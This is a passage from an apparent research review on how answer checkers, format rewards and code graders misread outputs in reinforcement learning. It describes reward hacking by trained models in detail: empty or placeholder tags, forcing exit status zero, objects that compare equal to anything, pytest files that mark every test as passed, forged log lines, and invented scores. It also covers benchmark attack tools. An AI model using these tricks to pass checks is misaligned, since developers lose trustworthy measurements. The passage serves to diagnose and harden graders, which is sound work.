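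### How far fixed responses can be trusted

Studies of real responses mostly find that rule-based math checkers are too strict. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites Huang and colleagues, who found that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. The TinyV study found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

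Those studies, like the ones by Verma, Xin and Hugging Face, measured checkers on saved text, so their error rates may not hold once a policy starts changing its output. A checker that accepts a number in unmarked prose may do little harm to a leaderboard, because the ranked models had no chance to adapt to it. Gupta and Joshi think fixed tests may understate how often a policy produces false positives it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

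Averages over saved responses also don't show how errors cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight responses per problem in which the checker's failures on the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problems. A checker that wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten may therefore make most of those errors on a few problems, where it rejects nearly every correct response and leaves the policy with little to learn from.

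## What do format rewards teach a model?

Instead of writing another fallback rule, a developer can give the policy a format reward for putting its answer where the extractor already looks. This reward depends only on the layout of the response, such as a box or a pair of tags, and not on whether the answer is right. Later recipes were modeled on the format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models.

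DeepSeek trained the first of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from a base model. The prompt asked it to reason between a pair of think tags and then answer between a pair of answer tags. For mathematics, coding and logic problems, the total reward was

accuracy reward + format reward,

with equal weights. The format reward encouraged the model to enclose its reasoning in the think tags, which made the reasoning easier to find and analyse. The accuracy reward also depended on layout, because on mathematics problems the checker needed the final answer in a specified form, such as a box.

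### A bonus or a gate

Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define f the same way for the format. DeepSeek's format reward is a bonus added to the accuracy reward, for a total of a + wf, where w is the bonus's weight. A gate instead multiplies the two, giving a × f, so a response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.

| Response | Bonus, w = 1 | Bonus, w = 0.2 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
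| Right answer, right format | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When format and correctness have equal weight, a well-formatted wrong answer gets the same reward as a badly formatted right one. This happens in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), where the total reward can be 0, 1 or 2. If the format weight w is more than 1, the wrong answer scores higher.

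The table assumes that the checker can read a right answer in the wrong format. If the extractor looks only in the required place, it misses that answer and *a* is also 0. Any positive bonus then gives the well-formatted wrong answer a higher reward than the badly formatted right one.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles with a reward that ranked a wrong answer in the right format above a right answer in the wrong format. They gave +1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one, and scored the answer only after validating the format. A wrong answer subtracted 1.5, so a wrong answer in the right format scored −0.5, while a right answer in the wrong format scored −1 at best.

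Making the bonus smaller helps less than the table suggests, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses. Suppose a policy writes eight wrong responses to a hard problem, and four of them have the right format. With a bonus of w = 1, the formatted responses get 1 and the others get 0. With w = 0.1, they get 0.1 and 0. Rescaling turns both sets of rewards into +1 and −1, so on problems the policy never solves, the size of the bonus doesn't affect how strongly it teaches the format.

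This can be useful early in training, because a gate gives all eight of those responses a zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. But a bonus can also make guessing attractive. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) found this in *FrameThinker* with a model that answers questions about long videos. The model could request extra frames before answering, but a badly written request risked a format error and a reward of zero. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames and answered immediately.

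As a hypothetical example, suppose a guess is right 25% of the time and never breaks the format. Suppose also that requesting frames breaks the format in 40% of attempts and leads to a right answer in 60% of the rest.

| Strategy | Average reward with a bonus of 1 | Average reward without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Request frames | 0.6 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.96 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

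The bonus reverses the ranking. He and colleagues dropped it and relied on the program that carried out the requests, which acted as a gate by ending the attempt at any invalid request. *InftyThink+* (2026) makes the same choice for a model that reasons in rounds. A program parses each round's output to build the next prompt, so a response that breaks the format never reaches an answer. The paper argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant and might teach the model to fill in templates.

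Neither argument helps with a policy that almost never produces the required format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* could do without a format reward because its base model already used the tags often. It also reports that more complicated reward functions left room for reward hacking in preliminary experiments.

### What a tag pattern accepts

DeepSeek did not release its training code, so developers who copied its reward had to write their own patterns. *SATQuest* (2025), which presents a checker for logic problems, prints two functions adapted from Hugging Face's Open-R1 library. One counts tags and pays 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. The other searches the whole response for a think block followed by an answer block, and pays the fraction of the text that the match covers. Applying the code by hand gives these rewards:

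| Response | Tag count | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|
| A think block, then an answer block | 1 | 1 |
| All four tags, with nothing between them | 1 | 1 |
| All four tags in reverse order | 1 | 0 |
| Two think blocks with a remark between them, then an answer block | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both blocks, then an equal amount of untagged text | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both blocks, with a blank line between them | 1 | 0 |

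The pattern search accepts two think blocks because it allows any text after the first opening tag, including more tags. It rejects the blank line because it permits only one whitespace character between the blocks, and a blank line needs two. Scaling the reward by the fraction of the response that the match covers is a sensible precaution, since a search that only checked for a match would give full reward to a response with any amount of text before or after the blocks. But a response with the four tags and no content inside them gets full reward from both functions.

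The designer presumably wants the model to reason and then answer, but neither function tests whether it does. Xie and colleagues saw their policy exploit this under an early, looser set of rules. It skipped the think block, put its reasoning in the answer block, guessed repeatedly, or resumed thinking after answering. Sometimes it repeated the question or filled the think block with phrases like "thinking process here".

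Xie and colleagues responded by requiring each tag exactly once and in the right order, which a pattern can enforce. They also required genuine reasoning, which is much harder to express as a pattern. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* approximates this by requiring at least 100 characters of reasoning, which rules out an empty block but not 100 characters of filler. Xie and colleagues describe their final reward as nearly unhackable, which is probably truer of the layout than of the reasoning.

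Misplaced tags can also lead to the wrong reward when a developer uses tags to classify responses. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) examines models that can either reason first or answer directly, and that earn more for a correct direct answer. In one such system, AutoThink, the prompt already contained the opening think tag, so a response that began with the closing tag counted as a direct answer. In an example from the paper, the model began with the closing tag, reasoned anyway, and received the higher reward for its correct answer, 204.

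In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model learned to submit the tags with placeholders inside, such as "your answer here". The checker was a language model that was given the abstract of a real paper as a reference. It filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract, and awarded a 1. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to almost 1 by the eleventh. The developers found the problem by reading responses that had earned full reward. They fixed the checker because it had supplied the missing content.

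A stricter format can still remove some opportunities for reward hacking. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a language model to score solutions step by step. Without a rule requiring exactly one answer tag, one box and nothing after the answer, the policy learned to append unrelated problems that it had already solved. The scoring model evaluated the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The format rule made the scorer evaluate the right solution but did not make it better at judging that solution. The policy found other ways to exploit the scorer, such as putting a whole solution into one step to earn a perfect score of one out of one.

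### Paying only for a box

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with a reward based only on layout. Every response with at least one non-empty box received a 1, whatever the box contained. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 percentage points from 49.4%. This was about half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

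Random rewards, assigned as if by coin toss, produced an even larger gain of 21.4 points. The model therefore probably didn't learn its mathematics from the information in either reward. Shao and colleagues think that training brought out habits the model already had. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were more accurate when it wrote code.

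Their breakdown of the box-only run at step 150 shows how much this habit mattered. By then the model solved 71.4% of the problems, or 110 more than at the start. That is a gain of 22 percentage points, so the "half" depends on when one measures. The model had switched from prose to code on 152 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.7% to 78.3%, which accounts for 83 of the 110 additional right answers. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a box only in responses without the word "python", the format reward stopped improving this model.

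The connection between a box and Python isn't obvious. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward result to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. They show that clipping can strengthen behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards carry no information. A reward for boxes may also discourage responses that repeat themselves until they run out of space, because these never reach a box. Shao and colleagues mention reduced repetition as another habit that training can bring out.

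In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', and argued that part of the reported gains came from scoring the base models too low. Shao and colleagues' model reached only 63.2% on MATH-500 after being rewarded for boxes, while Zeng and colleagues report 63.6% for the same base model before training. The two groups used different evaluation setups, so the comparison is rough, but the format reward may mostly have recovered performance that a different prompt would have produced without training. Shao and colleagues found that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score.

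Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards, including format-only ones, lead Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the MATH training and validation sets are similar. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this suspicion. On the 2024 AIME, the format reward raised accuracy by 10.3 points and the true reward by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

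The gains also depended on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness usually didn't help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* suggests that the model family is only part of the explanation. It trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the effect depended on whether a mathematics instruction came with the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt and the starting model can therefore affect what a policy learns, even when the reward carries no information about correctness.

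### When the habit overrides the request

A format reward can teach a habit that persists when a user asks for a different format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school problems with a reward that required boxed answers. They then asked it to write the answer after "####". Before training, 95.45% of its responses followed this instruction. In four of five training runs, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost all the responses that didn't follow the instruction used a box instead. In the fifth run, the share rose by 2.5 points.

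The effect was lopsided, since models trained to write "####" still used a box in at least 99.55% of responses when asked for one. Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on example solutions that differed only in the final marker, and that marker determined which format the model handled better. This is good evidence that training creates the preference, though the fifth run shows that the preference doesn't have to conflict with later requests.

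None of this matters if only the policy's own checker will parse its outputs. But a model that other programs will use also has to follow their formats, and an evaluation that uses the training format would not reveal a failure to do so.

### How layout inflates a gain

Accuracy under a strict checker mixes two things, getting the answer right and putting it in the right place. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, for a small Qwen model,

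strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × share of responses with the required tags,

with an error of at most 2.5 percentage points across its experiments. Suppose a base model is right 60% of the time and uses the tags in half its responses. Its strict accuracy is about 30%. If training only teaches it to use the tags every time, strict accuracy doubles to 60%, although the model solves no more problems than before.

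Chang and colleagues measured a similar case. Under a strict parser that required "####", Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 11.1% to 75.4% with training, a gain of 64.3 points. Under a lenient parser that fell back on the last number, the gain on the same responses was 4.6 points. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score to 54.4%, so most of the apparent gain was possible without training. Because the last number isn't always the model's answer, they also had people read responses in three settings. In all three, the gain was larger under the strict parser than under human reading, though the study doesn't rule out real improvement.

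Lyu's comparison of public extractors with a single fixed one, which also reads answers stated in ordinary text, measures this effect in models that other researchers have released. If a public extractor reports a gain g₁ and the fixed extractor finds g₂, the share due to layout is

(g₁ − g₂) / g₁.

On one multiple-choice question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes counts the trained model's answer and misses the base model's. Over 500 questions from the same test, the trained model's gain over the base model was 30.6 points when measured with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed extractor. It was 1.0 with a public extractor that also reads letters in the text, and one that looks for an "Answer:" line showed a loss of 1.8.

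For Lyu's four pairs of base and trained 7-billion-parameter models, the mean gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 once the effect of layout was removed, so layout accounted for 82% of the gain. Across a broader set of pairs, training raised the share of readable answers that were boxed from 26.6% to 58.3%. On free-form mathematics, both base and trained models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and there was almost no gain from layout when extractors read only boxes.

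Zeng and colleagues' group released all four trained models. Three of them are SimpleRL-Zoo models, and the reward the group describes for those three had no separate format term. A policy can evidently learn a layout from the prompt and the accuracy reward alone. Lyu cites a similar observation by Xiaomi's developers, who found that the first training steps mainly adapted their model to the answer extractor.

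The fixed extractor is Lyu's own, so the result could be an artifact of how it reads answers. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the correct answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The layout share based on their readings was 77%. They chose the same letter as the fixed extractor in 98.6% of the cases where it found one. Where it found nothing, the answers they recovered were more often correct for the trained models, so the fixed extractor had slightly underestimated the real gain. The sample was too small to establish whether 77% and 82% differ, and no person read the responses.

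The 82% also depends on which results Lyu pooled. The study made 616 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one benchmark with one prompt and one public extractor. The 82% comes from the 46 in which the public extractor reported a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' responses. Choosing comparisons by their reported gain might favour those where layout had inflated it. When Lyu pooled every comparison with a non-zero reported gain, the share fell to 75%, so this choice explains only a small part of the result.

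Other limits are more serious:

- The four pairs come from one research group and three base models, and the Qwen pairs supply 98.5% of the reported gain.
- Lyu chose the prompts and applied box-reading extractors to tests for which their developers hadn't used them. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of the error in any published score.
- A pilot with a different prompt gave a share of only 31% for one pair on one benchmark, where the main prompts gave 86% and 88%. Under the pilot's prompt, the base model often stated no readable answer at all, so most of the trained model's real gain came from stating one.

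The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with another recipe, DAPO, the layout share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained one rarely did so when not asked, so there was little change in layout that could be mistaken for a gain. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the claim to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair can't show whether the size, the recipe or the base model caused the difference.

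A strict format can also hide some of a trained model's ability. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-scored its trained models with a flexible extractor. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points for five of them and by 9.2 points for a sixth, which was trained with a smaller set of rewards and often put correct answers in the wrong tags.

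A developer can still require a strict format during training, where it gives the checker one definite place to look. Comparing the model before and after training needs a separate measurement. Lyu recommends naming the extractor behind every score and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, which a developer can check before training starts. Rescoring the saved responses with an extractor that can read both models' answers then shows how much of the gain comes from layout, without another training run.

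## How do code graders misread test results?

A code grader checks a programming problem by running the submitted program against tests. It infers the result from the test process's exit code and text output, and it can misread both. Running tests still looks safer than searching the model's text for a boxed answer, since a test result records what the program did.

Suppose a policy has to write a function called `median`, and one test requires that `median([1, 9, 2]) == 2`. A typical grader works in four steps:

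1. It puts the submitted code in place, usually inside a container, which is an isolated environment for running software.
2. It starts a test runner such as pytest, which calls the function and checks what it returns.
3. When the process ends, it collects the exit status and the console text.
4. It converts these into a pass or a fail for each test, and gives a reward of 1 if every required test passed.

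At each step, the grader uses something it can read as a substitute for what the designer wants to know.

| What the designer wants to know | What the grader reads | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Is the submitted code in place? | The status of the command that applied it | The script ignores a failure |
| Did the tests run and pass? | An exit status of zero | The process ended before the tests did |
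| Which tests passed? | Lines of console text | The parser mistakes a comment for a test name, or the submitted program wrote the line |
| Is the returned value right? | The outcome of an equality check | The returned object supplies the comparison |

### An exit status of zero

An exit status is a number that a process passes to the operating system when it ends. By convention, zero means that the process ended without reporting an error. Pytest returns zero when the tests it ran have passed and another number when one has failed, so the status is usually a fair summary of the results, but only if pytest finishes. Pytest calls the `median` function being tested inside its own process, so if that function ends the process with status zero, pytest ends too, before it compares any results. A grader that checks only the status would then reward a program that never computed a median.

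*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this trick in questions that test whether a model can tell a reward hack from a legitimate safeguard. The other questions concern a returned object that compares as equal to anything and a configuration file that makes pytest report every test as passed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, lists very similar loopholes among those other researchers have planted in training environments. Such tricks may have effects beyond the reward itself. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned reward hacking in coding environments also showed broader misalignment, including sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations.

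A grader that reads the console text as well as the status can still miss an early exit, because the log contains neither failures nor passes. The grader would accept this log if it only searches for failures, but reject it if it requires a recorded pass for each test.

A misleading status can also be accidental, for example when a broken installation prevents the runner from finding any tests. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system for generating programming benchmarks, therefore checks separately whether the test command ran, whether it printed test names and whether all the tests ran. A sample output in the paper labels the last check "mostTestsRan", a weaker condition.

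Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that a script in the audit's own code ran tests on partly patched code without reporting an error. The script applied each patch (a set of edits to existing code) with a command that kept the edits that fitted and dropped the rest. The command ended in `|| true`, which makes the shell report success even if the command fails. The strict version of that command couldn't fully apply any of the 25 patches that the audit had confirmed as passing. The benchmark's official grader had fallen back on a more tolerant tool for all of them. The same patch could therefore produce two different programs, depending on which tool applied it. Rajan replaced the step with one that stops if any part of a patch doesn't apply.

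### When the parser gets the test's name wrong

The best-documented misreadings of console text come from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 Python projects. A model writes a patch for each bug, and the grader checks one list of tests that should go from failing to passing and another that should keep passing. It reads the results from the console text using a separate parser for each project, made of handwritten regular expressions and averaging 23 lines of code.

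Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that these parsers often failed when a test's entry spanned several lines. Django, a web framework, prints some entries like this:

```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The first line names the test, and the second gives its description and result. The original parser found the line ending in "... ok" and took the text before those characters as the test's name, so it recorded a passing test called "Regression for #9362". In another Django task, it misparsed 55 tests, and one of the names it recorded was "Tests altering of the primary key."

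The mistake was easy to overlook because the benchmark's lists of required tests contained the same wrong names. The grader looked for "Regression for #9362", found it, and counted a pass. This can work for a long time, but if two tests share a description, the parser stores only one of their results. A test left out of the lists can fail without affecting the verdict.

The corrected parser checks whether the text before "ok" has the form of a Django test name. If not, it searches back through the lines for one that does. The version printed in the paper can still get the name wrong, because it stops searching at a blank line and keeps the test's description as the name.

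Yu and colleagues rebuilt the lists with the corrected parsers, then rescored patches that coding agents had submitted to two subsets of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. They also wrote new tests for tasks whose original tests were too weak. The table reports parser errors and weak tests separately.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose lists needed correcting | 164 of 300 | 271 of 500 |
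| Wrong patches exposed by the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Total reported | 176 | 169 |

The paper's headline figure of 345 combines the wrong patches exposed by the new tests with those found by correcting the parser. If each subset's total counts a patch only once, the corrected parser added 6 wrong patches in Lite, a small part of that subset's total, and 77 in Verified, nearly half.

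More than half of the lists contained errors, but these affected scores less than one might expect. With both corrections, the top two agents on Verified fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%, and 11 of the 45 rankings changed.

Graders can also wrongly fail a patch. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task where all eight agents' patches passed every test, but the grader marked them all as failures. The benchmark's maintainers later fixed the error. In two other tasks, the grader failed to set up or collect the tests, so no patch could have passed.

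These faults may be hard to avoid when every test framework prints its results differently. *SWE-Bench++* lists more than 20 log parsers for programs in about ten languages. The list mentions a structured format for only two of the parsers, JSON for one Ruby framework and XML for one C++ framework.

### When the submitted program writes the log

A grader can parse a test log correctly and still count output from the submitted program as a test result. The program runs in the same environment as the tests and can usually print to the same console, so it may have printed the line that reports a pass. The program can also interfere with the test runner. SWE-bench's grader restores the official test files before running them but leaves other files that a patch has added. One of these can be a configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass.

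The designer wants to know what the test runner found, but the grader reads a log that can also contain forged result lines. A stricter grammar for log lines wouldn't help, because the forged lines already follow the format. The grader wrongly accepts text as a test result because of where it appears, which Sassaman and colleagues warned against in network software.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found this problem in several well-known benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to examine a benchmark's grader and build an attack that scores as highly as possible without solving any tasks. It reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its attacks got nearly perfect scores on nine. One of the researchers' eight classes of flaw is trusting output that the tested model can influence. They list this as a major flaw in four of the ten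 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

Those scores measure what a determined attack can do, not how often models cheat. Some newer graders are also harder to exploit. Rajan asked a model to attack the grading software of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Only one attack worked, on a task that requires a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The submission disabled part of that checking, and the grader accepted the proof. No attack on the test runner or the reward file succeeded.

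The argument about formal languages applies only partly to code graders. A designer can require boxed answers to follow a simple grammar, but can't require this of submissions that have to be programs. The designer can still choose a simple format for the test results and decide which process may write them.

### An equality check that the submission controls

Even a test that runs to the end depends on an equality check. When Python evaluates `median([1, 9, 2]) == 2`, it normally calls the comparison method of the object on the left. That method is part of Python if `median` returns an ordinary number, but if it returns an object of a type defined in the submission, the submission also supplies the method, which can return `True` for any comparison. The exit status and the log are then accurate, because the test did pass, but the grader has misread the value that `median` returned.

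Math checkers avoid this problem because a response supplies only text, and the checker's own code does the comparison. That code may make mistakes, such as accepting 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, but the policy can't replace it.

An equality check can also go wrong without interference from the model. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers by changing records in a database. The reward function finds the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, then leaves the database in that state. Chen's own evaluation software scored each conversation again after it ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself.

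The original records showed a correct database in 4,194 of 4,320 conversations. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents, and a different agent came first after the replay. The benchmark's standard software doesn't read the database again, so its scores were unaffected. Each program worked as its developer had intended, but the second relied on the first leaving the database unchanged.

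### What happened when one benchmark hardened its graders

Thaman tested whether better-protected graders reduce this kind of exploitation. The study gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The models could run commands and had to write their results to files, which a script then graded. One task required a report with three numerical scores and a file containing a trained model. The script checked only that a model file with the right name existed, and never opened it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, noticed this, and submitted invented scores with an empty file.

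The ordinary version of each task imitated common practice, with the grading script in the model's workspace. The hardened version added four protections, which Thaman also tested one at a time:

| Protection | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step really took place | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
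| Grader outside the workspace, strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% without the protections and 82.8% with all of them. Thaman measured success in both versions by recomputing the results outside the model's workspace, so the first figure doesn't include attempts that passed the script without solving the task. This is good evidence that the protections didn't make the tasks harder to solve honestly.

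It is weaker evidence for strict parsing in particular. The protection that included strict parsing had the largest individual effect, but it also moved the grader and locked its files, and Thaman doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Individually, the four protections removed 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. These add up to 8.5, more than the original 6.5, so some of the protections must have stopped the same exploits. Many exploits also didn't involve parsing. In about a quarter, the model found answers or hints in nearby files and could then submit a correct result that any parser would accept.

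The models were already finished, and none had been trained against either version of the grader. A model trained against the hardened version for thousands of steps might find exploits that these models missed. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

### Weak tests are a different fault

A grader can read every result correctly and still reward a wrong program because the tests are too weak. One SWE-bench task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in two lists, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both lists have missing data. Yu and colleagues found a patch that passed this test but raised an error when only one list had missing data. A better parser would still record a pass, since the patch did what the test required. A developer can often correct a misreading by parsing the saved log again, but correcting weak tests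 means writing new ones and rerunning the program.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker found known-wrong patches that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure comes from the first version of Rajan's paper, and Rajan has since revised it. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the relevant tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the problem. The model's patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks. Rajan compared them with the correct fixes and found that on three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix itself. Excluding those three left 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

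The rate also depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the fix | Same, on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row most closely matches the situation of a policy in training, which wouldn't have access to the correct fix. The last column is a stricter count, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be a valid solution.

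These patches mostly exploited gaps in what the tests covered. One simply returned the particular value a test expected. Ordinary training data contains fewer such cases. Rajan examined 873 patches from a collection that developers had used to train a coding agent. The developers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, but no person checked its judgements.

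Zhang tested how training with weak tests affects a policy. Two groups of five training runs, each 400 steps long, used the same starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the same settings and the same 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In one group, the original tests determined the reward, with about three per problem. In the other, about 105 automatically generated tests per problem did. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test suite.

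The group with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the new problems, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other group, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The extra reward was therefore mostly measurement error, though a small loss of ability is still possible.

The extra tests had flaws too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the problem didn't allow, or a time limit. A developer who treated every failure on the extra tests as a wrong program would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as Zhang confirmed.

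The policy also didn't learn to seek out the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps, and untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results. Of the response groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, 11.9% had no program that also passed the extra ones, so GRPO had no better program to reinforce. The problems were short and the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for a stronger policy that can read the grader's files or end the grader's process.

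## What happens in training when the checker misreads?

GRPO reinforces the responses that score above their group's average, so one mistaken reward affects the whole group. For a response with reward rᵢ, this score, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a policy writes eight responses and two are correct. A perfect checker gives two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The table shows how the checker's mistakes change these numbers.

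| Checker's mistake | Correct response A | Correct response B | Wrong response C | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Rewards C | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects B | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects A and B, rewards C | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If the checker rejects both correct responses, the group provides no training signal. The case in the last row is worse, because the group reinforces only a mistake. That outcome is most likely on hard problems, where few of a group's responses are correct.

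### Errors that fall at random

A policy learns from thousands of such groups, so it matters whether the mistakes keep favouring the same kind of response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a checker error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on some other property of the problem or the response, such as its format or a particular word. Most parsing faults are systematic, since the code reads the same text the same way every time.

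For random errors, one number predicts the direction of learning. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR), and a wrong one earns an average equal to the false positive rate (FPR). The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A checker that rewards 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong responses earn more than correct ones.

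Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are wrong, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the difference between the two average rewards, and dividing by σ turns it into an advantage gap of J/σ. In their simplified model of training, p then changes at the rate

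dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. As long as the policy writes both correct and wrong responses, everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, accuracy stays where it is on average, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. Smaller positive values of J make learning slower but lead to the same final accuracy, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with randomly flipped rewards, and found the predicted switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

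Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had already found that training can tolerate a surprising amount of noise in the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of practical checkers, which are usually deterministic rules.

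### Does noise only cost time?

Judging by Rad and colleagues' own equation, training can take much longer when the checker rejects correct responses. The share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, if the checker never rejects a correct response, but only in proportion to 1/t if it rejects some at random. Halving the remaining errors then takes twice as much total training, instead of about 1.4 times as much.

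The division by σ causes this. Once nearly every response is correct, a checker without false negatives gives nearly identical rewards, so σ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences. Random false negatives prevent this by keeping the rewards varied. The policy should still reach the same accuracy eventually, but real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps.

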